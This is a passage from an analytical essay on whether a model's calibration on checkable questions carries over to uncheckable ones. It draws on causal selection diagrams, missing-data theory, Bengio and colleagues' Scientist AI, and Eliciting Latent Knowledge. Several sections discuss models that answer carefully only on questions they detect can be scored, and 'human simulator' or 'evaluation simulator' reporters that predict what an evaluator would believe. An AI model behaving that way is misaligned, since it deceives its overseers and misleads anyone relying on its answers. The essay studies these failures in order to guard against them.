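In the most favorable version of the diagram, the only arrow into R comes from the evidence. An arrow from the topic is also harmless, because the model reads the question, so the topic is part of the evidence. Every path from R to Y that starts backward through E is then blocked once we condition on E. The remaining path, R → $\tilde{Y}$ ← Y, runs through a collider that we leave alone. Following the steps that Mohan and Pearl use for the school study,

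$$
P(Y=1 \mid e) = P(Y=1 \mid e, R=1) = P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid e, R=1).
$$

The first equality follows from d-separation, and the second holds because a recorded answer equals the truth. The truth rate for each body of evidence is therefore the same among unanswered questions, and the transport formula for the calibration curve becomes

$$
P(Y=1 \mid F=p, R=0) = \sum_e P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid e, R=1)\, P(e \mid F=p, R=0).
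$$

Statisticians call such data "missing at random". *Missing data and cluster graphs* (2026) defines this to mean that the chance a value is missing may depend on observed variables but not on the missing value itself. In the school study, this would hold if older teenagers were less willing to reveal their weight, whatever they weighed. Mohan and Pearl complain that researchers often assume their data are missing at random without a good way to judge whether they are. A graph makes this easier to judge because it replaces a statement about probabilities with a list of reasons values go missing.

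The formula also needs support overlap, which is likely to fail for many uncheckable questions even when the independence holds. A diary may turn up that answers a question about a politician's private motives, and such cases can stand in for similar ones where no diary exists. But if nobody ever establishes the answer to some type of question, this version of the diagram doesn't justify transferring calibration to it.

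### When a hidden property also matters

Let H indicate whether a matter is contested, meaning that the people involved give conflicting accounts and have reasons to keep the issue open. Suppose neither the model nor the analyst can observe H. H has an arrow into R because contested matters less often end in a recorded answer. It has an arrow into Y because the account favored by the available evidence is less often true when a matter is contested. The path R ← H → Y stays open when we condition on the evidence, because the evidence does not include H.

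Suppose that, among statements with a score of 0.7, 80% are true in settled matters and 50% in contested ones:

| Statements that score 0.7 | Checkable | True | Uncheckable | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled matters | 80 | 64 | 30 | 24 |
| Contested matters | 40 | 20 | 90 | 45 |
| All | 120 | 84 (70%) | 120 | 69 (57.5%) |

At this score, the model is perfectly calibrated on the checkable questions and overconfident by 12.5 points on the uncheckable ones. The arithmetic is the same as for documents and testimony, but in that case the analyst could see which kind of evidence a statement was based on. Here, sorting the checkable questions by their evidence would not reveal the overconfidence.

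H can make R and Y dependent given E even without an arrow into Y. If the parties to a contested matter obscure the record, H has an arrow into the evidence, E. If the truth, Y, also affects E, conditioning on E opens the path R ← H → E ← Y.

Hünermund and Bareinboim describe an economics case with the same structure, James Heckman's study of 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. Wages were observable only for women who had chosen to work, and unmeasured factors could affect both that choice and the wage. Hünermund and Bareinboim conclude that removing the resulting bias requires either stronger assumptions or both measuring those factors and knowing their distribution in the whole population.

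Bareinboim and colleagues give the general form of this repair. If researchers measure H in the selected sample and also have unselected data on it, they can reweight. Applied to the unanswered questions,

$$
P(Y=1 \mid e, R=0) = \sum_h P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid e, h, R=1)\, P(h \mid e, R=0).
$$

Raters could, for example, grade every question, including those without answers, for how contested it is. In the table, this gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, which is correct. The researchers can use any set of variables that blocks the paths between R and Y, even if it leaves out the property that directly affects checking, but they need a graph they can trust to find such a set.

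*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi et al., 2026) measures how much selection can damage calibration in Microsoft's advertising system. A model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, and filters then remove some ads before an auction. Human or automated judges can label an ad's relevance whether or not the filters keep it, so the paper can compare calibration before and after filtering. The average gap between the stated probability and the share of relevant ads rose from 1.6–1.9 percentage points before filtering to about 8 points after it, even though the model had not changed. Nearly all of the bias arose among ads with similar scores, which implies that the filters depended on something related to relevance that the scores did not capture.

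They also give an exact condition. In the notation here,

$$
P(Y=1 \mid F=p, R=1) = P(Y=1 \mid F=p) + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, R \mid F=p)}{P(R=1 \mid F=p)}.
$$

A calibrated score therefore stays calibrated after selection if and only if truth and selection are uncorrelated at every score. This holds if selection depends only on the score. It also holds if selection uses the same information as the model and the score already reflects everything this information reveals about the truth.

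Somani and colleagues tested the role of extra information by simulating selection on public data. One model scored the cases and another selected 10% of them to keep. In an advertising dataset, selection shifted the average gap between outcome and score by less than 1 point when both models used the same features. When the selecting model had features that the scoring model lacked, the shift was 6.8 points if it kept the cases it rated highest and 7.7 points in the other direction if it kept the lowest. In a dataset on video views, however, the shift stayed below 1 point even with the extra features. Information that the scoring model lacks does harm only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome beyond what the score already does. The courts, journalists and historians who settle questions often have such information, because they interview people whose accounts were not available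 to the model.

### When the answer itself matters

The problem is more serious if the truth has an arrow directly into R. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) uses the term self-masking for a variable that causes its own missingness. Mohan and Pearl give the example of obese students who are too embarrassed to reveal their weight. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a study of a training program in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often.

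Questions about wrongdoing can have the same structure. A bank transfer or a confession may eventually prove that an official took a bribe, but if the official did not, there is usually nothing to find and the question stays open. Suppose that half of the accusations with the same body of evidence are true, and that people establish the answer for 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 accusations, 450 true and 150 false ones get an answer, so 75% of the answered accusations are true. Of the 400 unanswered ones, 50 are true, or 12.5%. A model that learned from the answered cases to give accusations with this evidence a probability of 0.75 would be far too confident about the unanswered ones.

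The record cannot reveal this, because a different explanation fits it equally well:

| | Truth affects checking | Truth does not affect checking |
|---|---|---|
| True accusations overall | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a true accusation gets an answer | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a false accusation gets an answer | 30% | 60% |
| Accusations with an answer | 60% | 60% |
| True among those with an answer | 75% | 75% |
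| True among those without an answer | 12.5% | 75% |

The model's owner can observe only the fourth and fifth rows, which are identical. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models to prove that recovery from the selected sample is impossible when the outcome affects selection.

The evidence on unanswered questions can sometimes rescue the situation. Mohan and Pearl show that researchers can recover the full distribution in some cases where a variable causes its own missingness. To see how, suppose that a clue is present for 80% of the true accusations and 20% of the false ones, and that only the truth affects whether an accusation gets an answer. The owner then sees these numbers:

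| | Answered, true | Answered, false | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the clue | 360 | 30 | 110 |
| Without the clue | 90 | 120 | 290 |

Let a be the number of unanswered true accusations for each answered true one, and b the same ratio for false ones. Since the clue has no effect of its own on checking, the ratios are the same in both rows:

$$
360a + 30b = 110, \qquad 90a + 120b = 290.
$$

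The solution is a = 1/9 and b = 7/3. Of the 110 unanswered accusations with the clue, 40 are therefore true (36%), compared with 92% of the answered accusations with the clue. Of the 290 unanswered accusations without it, 10 are true (3%), compared with 43% of the answered ones without it.

This method needs no answers from the uncheckable questions, but it works only if there is no arrow from the clue to R. Incriminating clues tend to prompt investigations, and the two ratios would then differ between the rows, so the equations would give wrong results. The most favorable version of the diagram assumes that checking depends on the evidence and not on the truth, while this method assumes the reverse, so neither solution works if checking depends on both.

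A direct effect of the truth on checking is less of a concern for forecasts. People choose the questions before anyone knows the outcome, so the truth can affect the record only through questions that are later annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* puts the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, at about 8%. Losing 8% of the questions can change the overall truth rate by at most 8 percentage points. For questions about the past, people often decide what to investigate after the truth has left traces, so no comparable limit applies.

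### When the record differs from the truth

The derivation for the favorable version replaced the truth with the recorded answer, which is valid only if recorded answers are correct. If graders make mistakes, the record gives $P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid F=p, R=1)$, the model's calibration against the graders' judgments.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, language-model agents resolved the questions. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled instead of answering. The paper estimates an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

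Random grading errors make a good model look worse than it is. If graders reverse 5% of their verdicts at random, they will mark only 94% of statements as true in a group where 99% are. A perfectly calibrated model, which would have 99% confidence in those statements, would then seem overconfident.

Errors that the graders share with the model are more dangerous because they hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to 100 statements because newspapers report them, and the graders consult the same newspapers. The graders mark 90 as true, but only 80 are. The model looks perfectly calibrated, and the diagram needs an arrow from E to $\tilde{Y}$ to explain why.

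The forecasting paper gives some reason to expect such an arrow. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind most of the resolving agents, tended to take search snippets at face value. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster the paper reports on. Only two answers in 100 were reversed, so shared errors could not have distorted the results much in this case. But the expert could establish that only because the correct answers could be found by looking carefully.

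Forecasters often avoid grading errors by asking about the record itself. "Will the statistics office report unemployment above 5%?" is easier to settle than "Will unemployment be above 5%?" because the office's report is the answer. Somani and colleagues similarly define relevance by a written rubric and state that their calibration is agreement with that rubric, which is sensible for an advertising system. Uncheckable questions have no report or rubric, so at best the transferred curve would estimate how often a grader, if one had existed, would have agreed with the model.

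The difference between truth and verdict is central to Scientist AI. Its training data would record a grader's verdict only as a claim, but scoring the Predictor still requires the truth. Scoring against verdicts instead would favor a predictor that had learned what graders tend to say, the kind of imitation Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

### Do uncheckable questions form a population?

All of these versions assume a population of uncheckable questions with a definite mix of topics and evidence, because a calibration curve is an average over such a population. We have a list of the checkable questions but not of the uncheckable ones, and anyone can invent more of those. The truth rate at a given score therefore depends on whose questions we count. In the example of settled and contested matters, the truth rate at a score of 0.7 is 57.5% if a quarter of the uncheckable statements concern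 settled matters and 65% if half of them do.

The wording of the statements also affects how calibrated a model looks. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to every accusation of bribery in the earlier example and to every corresponding claim of innocence. Among the answered questions, 75% of the accusations and 25% of the claims of innocence are true. Among the unanswered ones, the figures are 12.5% and 87.5%. Because each accusation is paired with its denial, exactly half of the statements in each set are true, and the model looks perfectly calibrated in both. Its probabilities for accusations are badly wrong in both sets, but the opposite errors on the denials cancel them out.

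It is also hard to choose a reference class for an unusual question. An outbreak that left no samples belongs to the class of all outbreaks, the class of outbreaks near a laboratory, and the class of outbreaks in countries with poor records. The share caused by laboratory accidents may differ among these classes. The diagram requires the narrowest class, which includes only questions with the same evidence, but that class may contain only one outbreak.

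Bengio and colleagues choose the population based on how people will use the system. They assume a distribution over the queries the Predictor will receive after training and state their overconfidence result relative to it. As training continues, the share of these queries on which the Predictor is confident but the Bayesian posterior is not should approach zero. They acknowledge that rare queries may still produce overconfident answers.

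This is also a reasonable choice for the owner of a model. The target population is then the questions that users or a guardrail will send to the model, and the owner can record those questions and their evidence even without knowing the correct answers. But the resulting curve applies to those users and may be wrong for others. It also gives little protection against someone who searches for questions the model gets wrong.

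### Statements with no definite truth value

By definition, an uncheckable question has a true answer, but some questions that appear to fit the definition may not have one. For example, if a negotiator half meant to keep a promise, the statement "the negotiator was insincere" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Bengio and colleagues allow only statements that are either true or false. They exclude "Red is the best color" but allow a statement that a particular person prefers red. They also limit their guarantees of accuracy to claims with determinate truth values. Attributing a judgment to a particular person works well for matters of taste. It is less useful for words like "insincere", because naming the person who called the negotiator insincere only changes the question to what that person said.

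Ambiguity is a separate problem from vagueness. If a statement has two possible readings, the Predictor's score should reflect the uncertainty about which one the speaker intended. If both readings are equally likely, and the statement has a 0.9 probability of being true under one and 0.3 under the other, the score should be 0.6. An ambiguous statement still has a definite truth value once someone settles the reading, whereas a vague statement may have no reading that makes it definite.

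Vagueness also affects the diagram because it causes missing answers. Question writers discard ambiguous questions, and platforms annul those they cannot settle, so the record contains hardly any vague statements, while the uncheckable questions may contain many. Suppose a model gives 100 uncheckable statements a score of 0.7. Of these, 20 have no definite truth value, and 56 of the other 80 are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated on those 80. The truth rate for all 100 is 56% if we count the vague statements as false and 76% if we count them as true. More data would not narrow this range, because it comes from a choice about how to count the vague statements.

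Questions about what would have happened raise a similar issue. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that a fully specified structural causal model gives a definite answer to every such question, because it fixes the background factors as well as the equations. On that view, an abandoned plan either would or would not have killed people. But if the outcome would have depended on genuine chance, there may be only a probability of deaths. A score of 0.3 could then be exactly right even though there is no Y to compare it with.

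The owner of a model can avoid some of these problems by asking more precise questions. For example, "Before signing, the negotiator told a colleague that he would break the promise" is either true or false, even if no one ever finds out which. But a negotiator can be insincere without telling anyone, so a well-calibrated answer to the more precise question may not settle whether he was sincere.

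## Which invariance assumptions would the world model have to satisfy?

To apply a model's record to uncheckable questions, its owner has to make five assumptions. The list below and its examples are illustrations, not published results. The list includes both S and R because checkability may act as a cause or only as a filter.

| Assumption | Form in the diagram |
|---|---|
| What makes a statement true is the same for checkable and uncheckable questions | No arrow from S into Y |
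| The evidence captures whatever links checkability to truth | No open path from S or R to Y after conditioning on E |
| The model answers by the same rule whether or not anyone can check it | No arrow from S or R into F |
| Statements keep their meaning | Y stands for the same property in both sets of questions |
| Support overlaps | None; the condition is that P(e) > 0 wherever P*(e) > 0 |

The prospect of an audit can change what people do, so the truth mechanism may differ between audited and unaudited contracts. Suppose officials know which contracts will be audited, but the contract files do not show it. Officials who are offered a bribe accept it 10% of the time on contracts due for audit and 40% of the time on the others. A model trained on the audited contracts would give a probability of 0.1 to the statement that an official accepted the bribe on an unaudited contract, but 40% of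 such statements are true. Adding the audit schedule to the files would not help, because only audited contracts can be checked, and the data would still contain no examples of how officials behave when they expect no audit.

The assumption about evidence is broader, since an arrow from S into Y is itself an open path, but some of its failures are easier to repair. Suppose a coroner orders autopsies more often when a relative phones with a suspicion, and nobody notes the call in the file. Among deaths with otherwise identical files, 40% of those with a call and 5% of those without are poisonings. If 80% of the autopsied deaths but only 10% of the others involved a call, a model calibrated on the autopsies would assign the others a 0.33 probability of poisoning, when the correct figure is 0.085. Logging the calls would solve the problem, because some autopsies take place without a call, so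 the model could learn both rates. This assumption also fails when shifting base rates mislead a model that reasons from effects to causes.

A model violates the assumption that it answers checkable and uncheckable questions by the same rule if it detects which questions its developers can score and gives careful probabilities only for those. Its track record then reflects a way of answering that it doesn't use for the other questions.

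A question can also change meaning between checkable and uncheckable cases. Suppose people settle "Did the minister lie?" by checking whether the minister's statement was false, but users who ask it about an unrecorded meeting want to know whether the minister knew the statement was false. If 80% of such statements are false but only 50% are knowingly false, a model that is perfectly calibrated on the settled questions will give 0.8 when its users need 0.5. The diagram cannot reveal this mistake, because the analyst has drawn one node for two different properties.

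A selection diagram cannot show support overlap, because d-separation describes independence between variables, not which cases occur. For example, historians can check many claims about the private deliberations of governments whose archives have opened. But if a certain kind of secretive regime has never opened its archives, the checkable record contains no cases of that kind, however accurate the diagram is.

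If all five assumptions hold, the owner can compute the calibration curve for uncheckable questions with the transport formula.

### Truth or the checker's verdict

The assumption about the model's rule is harder to satisfy than it looks, because two different rules can give the same answer to every checkable question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI system protects a diamond. The system contains a predictor that takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting picture may look the same. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

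The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train a "reporter", an additional part of the system that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. But they can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that might result. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe. Four invented cases show the difference:

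| What happens | What the camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photo over the lens | A photo with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | Apparently the diamond | No | No | Yes |

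People can supply reliable answers only for the first three rows, where the reporters agree. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and the data give no reason to expect one instead of the other. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

One idea for favoring the direct translator is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a human would consider possible. Its answers would vary, but the variation would carry no information about the diamond.

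Neither reporter needs an arrow from checkability to the score. The human simulator follows the same rule on every question, and that rule gives true answers on the checkable ones. So besides ruling out the arrow, the owner has to assume that the model's rule would remain a good guide to the truth where people could no longer recognize a wrong answer.

If support overlap held exactly, this distinction would do no harm. Both reporters compute their answers from the evidence, so if they agree on all the evidence behind checkable questions, they can differ only on evidence that no checkable question has. But in practice analysts have to group similar cases, and a normal picture of an untouched vault could easily fall into the same group as a normal picture of a perfect fake. If a tenth of the normal pictures in uncheckable cases show a fake, a human simulator that is nearly certain each one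 shows an untouched vault will be wrong about a tenth of them, despite a perfect record on checkable questions.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. In one of their examples, a system judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels ordinary code correctly but cannot spot subtle, deliberately hidden faults. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label work equally well until the system meets such faults.

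According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that adapts optimally to changes in its environment is an evaluation simulator. According to another, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI.

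The results of Friedl and colleagues cover only systems that state a single best guess rather than a probability, and they assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. The theorem about a perfect evaluator shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods tend to favor some of the rules that fit the data over others, so a case for trusting a model on uncheckable questions has to explain why its training would favor the truth.

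### The accuracy argument for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues try to give such an explanation in their 2026 paper. They call a statement *observable* if it could enter the data as a direct observation, or if its truth follows from statements that could. All other statements, including those about people's intentions, are unobservable.

Uncheckable questions include questions about unobservable matters and questions about observable matters that nobody observed or recorded. For example, whether it rained on a particular hillside in 1750 is observable in this sense, even if nobody wrote it down.

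The paper's "selection variables" identify the statements that became training records. They are closer to the checkability indicator R and are not selection nodes. Nothing else in the model causes them, but only true statements can become records, so selection must be statistically related to truth even though no arrow connects the two. The Bayesian posterior will handle this relation correctly only if the prior describes it correctly.

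The paper's argument has rough counterparts to the five assumptions:

| Assumption | Nearest counterpart in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Shared truth mechanism | Past-future mechanism sharing (Requirement 3.32) |
| Evidence captures the link to checkability | Exogenous selection variables and informative data (Requirement 3.16) |
| Same rule for answering | Truth of claims as latent variables (Requirement 4.6) and factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10) |
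| Same meaning | Adequate semantics (Assumption 4.11) |
| Support overlap | Convergence on deployment queries (Assumption 4.13) |

#### Shared mechanisms

Past-future mechanism sharing requires every future variable to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable. Bengio and colleagues justify this on the grounds that causal laws don't change over time. Rain in 2030 follows the same physics as rain in 1990, so what the Predictor has learned about one applies to the other. They add that more data may change which mechanism the Predictor considers likely, but the mechanism itself stays the same.

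This requirement links the past to the future, but uncheckable questions need a link to checkable ones. The paper counts as past both the statements in the dataset and anything that could have caused them, observed or not. A negotiator's sincerity next year may share its mechanism with the sincerity of negotiators twenty years ago, but nobody recorded their sincerity either. The data then constrain the mechanism only through its effects, such as letters and broken promises, and several mechanisms may fit those equally well. The requirement helps even less with questions about past events, such as the origin of an outbreak, because it doesn't specify whether one past variable shares a mechanism with another.

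#### Facts behind claims

Most of the training data consists of claims, so the Predictor might learn to predict what people say instead of what is true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why someone made it. If several chemists write that a compound is toxic, "the compound is toxic" must be among the latent statements that could explain their writing. The Predictor then estimates the probability of that statement and adjusts the estimate according to how well the statement helps explain the data.

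The Explainer must consider the truth, but this does not guarantee that the truth will explain much of the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, and call this assumption factual latent dominance. People's beliefs usually result from the state of the world, and one fact can explain what many people write in many contexts. A model that includes the fact should therefore describe the data more compactly than one that treats each claim separately. Bengio and colleagues present the assumption as a premise that still needs to be validated.

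The premise is most plausible when many sources have independent access to the fact. Laboratories that measure a compound's melting point tend to agree because the compound has that melting point. For a politician's secret intention, most sources rely on the same public record and on one another. "The politician intended to deceive" then explains what the sources say little better than "the public record suggests deception" does. Compactness therefore does little to make the Predictor distinguish the two claims, even though a truth reporter and an evaluation simulator would disagree when only one claim is true.

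Bengio and colleagues address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor uses the same language for observed and latent statements, so users can ask about the fact itself instead of what someone would say about it. The Explainer must also state the latent facts behind an answer, and those statements affect the final probability. A plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalizes. This penalty discourages explanations that contradict each other or the data, but a consistent account of what a well-informed checker would conclude could avoid it. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem, because the Predictor may contain beliefs that it cannot express in words.

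#### Meaning

The assumption of adequate semantics is that the trained Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data logically require it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement's meaning is constrained by its connections to paraphrases, translations, implications, contradictions and relevant measurements. A hidden second meaning would disrupt these connections and make the data harder to compress. They expect the Predictor to express uncertainty or the system to abstain where the connections are weak.

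Measurements do much to fix what words mean, because they connect sentences to something other than more sentences. The use of "hot" has to fit thermometer readings. "Insincere" has paraphrases and implications, but no instrument measures insincerity, so a Predictor could use the word to mean "would look insincere to an investigator" without contradicting itself, and it might not express any uncertainty.

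#### Convergence where users ask

The remaining assumption is about the queries that the Predictor receives after training. Let $\lambda_n$ be their distribution, $Q_t$ the Predictor after t steps of training, and $P_n$ the Bayesian posterior given n observations. Bengio and colleagues assume that, for some error margin $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero,

$$
\lambda_n\big(\,|Q_t - P_n| > \delta_t\,\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.
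$$

In words, the share of user queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the posterior goes to zero. If most user queries are about private motives, this already assumes that what training achieves on other queries extends to private motives.

The paper does give a reason to expect convergence. Its training objective reaches zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query. The prior and the data define the posterior, so in principle, training can correct an answer about a private motive without anyone knowing the motive, which ordinary supervised learning cannot do. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment as an optimization problem.

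But real training stops before the objective reaches zero. If only one training query in a billion is about private motives, large errors on such queries would barely affect the average. A separate requirement gives safety-related queries a minimum share of the training. The paper sets no such minimum for uncheckable questions in general, although a developer could add one.

#### What the guarantees cover

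Bengio and colleagues derive two results about accuracy from these premises. Proposition 4.16 concerns observable statements whose truth follows from the observed data, such as the result of a calculation. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor can sort these statements into true, false and unknown as well as an ideal Bayesian with unlimited data could. They note that most statements are not of this kind.

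Claim 4.18 extends the argument to uncertain and even unobservable matters. Nobody can observe whether a negotiator was insincere, but "the posterior probability that he was insincere is below 0.3" is a mathematical statement about the prior and the data. It has a definite answer that enough computation would reveal. If the Predictor is within δ of the posterior, then

$$
\ell + \delta < Q < h - \delta \quad \text{implies} \quad \ell < P_n < h.
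$$

For example, a Predictor that gives 0.20 and is accurate to within 0.05 guarantees that the posterior is between 0.15 and 0.25. This is a clever way to turn an uncheckable question into one that is checkable in principle. However, it checks the posterior and not the negotiator. For a given body of evidence e, the Predictor's total error is

$$
Q - P^*(Y=1 \mid e) = \underbrace{(Q - P_n)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\big(P_n - P^*(Y=1 \mid e)\big)}_{\text{error of the posterior}},
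$$

where the asterisk again marks the uncheckable questions. The guarantees limit only the approximation error. If the posterior is 0.20 where half of such statements are true, a perfect Predictor will be wrong by 0.30.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. They use "honesty" to mean faithfulness to the posterior, and they write that the posterior itself can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a mistaken model. They assume that some causal model available to the Predictor is correct and that the data become more informative as they accumulate. But even in the limit, the data need to reveal only as much about the causal model as the observable variables do, so two models that agree on everything observable but disagree about intentions would both remain consistent with the data.

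### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated everywhere

A Bayesian posterior is automatically calibrated on all questions according to its own prior. The earlier calculation for a score that uses all the evidence still works if the prior replaces the actual frequencies, so the Bayesian expects a fraction p of the statements with score p to be true. If the evidence shows whether a question is checkable, the Bayesian expects the same among uncheckable questions alone, even without a record of past success.

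*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistical software Stan, describes a way to test programs that compute Bayesian posteriors. Programmers draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it and compute a posterior from the data. Over many repetitions, the 90% posterior intervals should contain the parameter 90% of the time. The test works because the simulated parameters are drawn from the same prior the program uses. It can show that a program computes the posterior correctly, but not that the prior fits the real world.

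Dawid's 1982 theorem is the long-run version. Each day's forecast error, the outcome minus the probability, has an expected value of zero given everything the forecaster knew the day before. The forecaster therefore expects the errors to cancel out, like the gains and losses from a long series of fair bets.

Without feedback, the errors may not cancel. Suppose a Bayesian considers it equally likely that 50% or 90% of a thousand negotiators were insincere, and has no evidence that distinguishes one negotiator from another. The Bayesian then gives each negotiator a 0.7 probability of having been insincere, the average of the two rates, but is sure that the actual share is not close to 70%. The independence that Kadane and Lichtenstein require fails because all thousand judgments depend on the same unknown, the overall rate of insincerity.

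Dawid considered the theorem a serious problem for the Bayesian theory of rational belief. A coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, whatever the record shows, although real forecasters often are miscalibrated. Kadane replied, in a published comment on the paper, that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. *The calibration question* (1984) proposes judging calibration by a person's whole body of opinion instead of by long-run frequencies. By that definition, every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated, which makes the term useless for deciding whose probabilities to trust.

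Dawid shows that a forecaster will be calibrated in fact if its set of possible models includes the one that generates the data, its prior does not exclude that model, and the data eventually identify it. Oakes (1985) shows that every forecasting system needs such conditions, because for any system one can construct a world in which it fails, such as one where it rains on 80% of the days for which the system forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

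Uncheckable questions typically violate the condition that the data identify the right model. In the earlier example of bribery accusations, 12.5% of the unanswered ones are true if truth affects checking and 75% if it does not. Both explanations predict the same record, so the record cannot change their relative probabilities, and the prior determines the answer:

| Prior probability that truth affects checking | Probability given to an unanswered accusation |
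|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% |

Three Bayesians with these priors would each expect to be calibrated, and a million more answered accusations would not reduce their disagreement. The transport assumption is now part of the prior, where it is harder to see than a missing arrow in a diagram.

A forecaster who gets feedback can discover a mistake of this kind, but uncheckable questions provide no outcomes to examine. Dawid describes a forecaster who assumes each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of other days. The forecasts will look calibrated overall. But if rain tends to follow rain, they will be too low on days after rain, and anyone who examines those days separately will notice.

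Bengio and colleagues intend to use a broad, neutral prior, and suggest one that gives more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. Such a prior is a transport assumption. A model with a single rule for how insincere people write is shorter than a model with one rule for checkable cases and another for uncheckable ones, so the Predictor will default to a shared mechanism unless there is evidence against it in the data. This is often sensible, as when scientists apply a law of physics to a distant galaxy. But it would be a mistake in the bribery example if truth does affect checking, because a model without that effect would probably have a shorter description.

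### Does robustness require a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a reason to expect capable systems to learn the right mechanisms, whatever their prior. It proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Researchers already knew the converse, that a causal model is enough for adapting to such changes.

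The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified, invented example, an agent bets on whether it will rain. We tell it that, with probability q, someone will seed the clouds and make rain certain. If the natural chance of rain is θ, the chance is now q + (1 − q)θ, and an agent that bets well will switch its bet to rain when that chance passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, its choices imply that θ is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating this while fixing the air pressure at different levels would show how the chance of rain depends on air pressure.

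Richens and Everitt show that perfect choices under all mixtures of such interventions reveal the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's score. If the choices are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered probabilities have an error roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice does not affect the environment and the best choice depends on how the environment works. Prediction is such a problem as long as the prediction does not influence events.

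The theorem fits the earlier finding that one record can require two different corrections. A model that adapts to changes in both the evidence and the base rate must have learned which causes which. Learning this usually requires information beyond the record, such as experiments or background knowledge.

Later papers have broadened the result. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) to agents whose choices do affect the environment. Richens, Everitt and two co-authors followed the original result with *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies what an agent must know to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

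The theorem assumes an agent that performs well under many changes, but the owner of a predictor cannot observe how well the predictor performs on uncheckable questions. Good performance across many checkable topics would support the conclusion that the predictor has learned the mechanisms behind those topics. The theorem also covers only variables that influence the score. If a private motive affects no scored answer, an agent can perform perfectly without representing that motive.

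Even a predictor with a correct causal model might not report what the model implies. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, but training may produce an agent with a different goal that led to the same behavior during training. An evaluation simulator may need an excellent model of the world, including the evaluator, to predict the evaluator's mistakes.

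The theorem also leaves out selection bias, the most likely reason for answered and unanswered questions to differ. Richens and Everitt consider changes that amount to interventions on the environment, and they note that selection bias does not naturally take this form. A predictor could therefore adapt to every intervention in the theorem and still be miscalibrated on unanswered questions, because the theorem does not require it to have learned why people left them unanswered.

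## Can these assumptions be tested without the missing answers?

Suppose the owner of a model has unlimited evidence, scores and answers for the checkable questions, and unlimited evidence and scores for the uncheckable ones. These data still cannot show that the diagram needs no selection node pointing into the truth. To prove this, as in the earlier impossibility proofs, it is enough to give two models that fit the same data but differ on the missing answers. The two models below, like the other invented examples in this section, are illustrations and not published results.

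Let S be 0 for checkable questions and 1 for uncheckable ones, and let U stand for background factors. The two models are

$$
\text{Model 1: } Y = g(E, U), \qquad \text{Model 2: } Y = g(E, U) \oplus S,
$$

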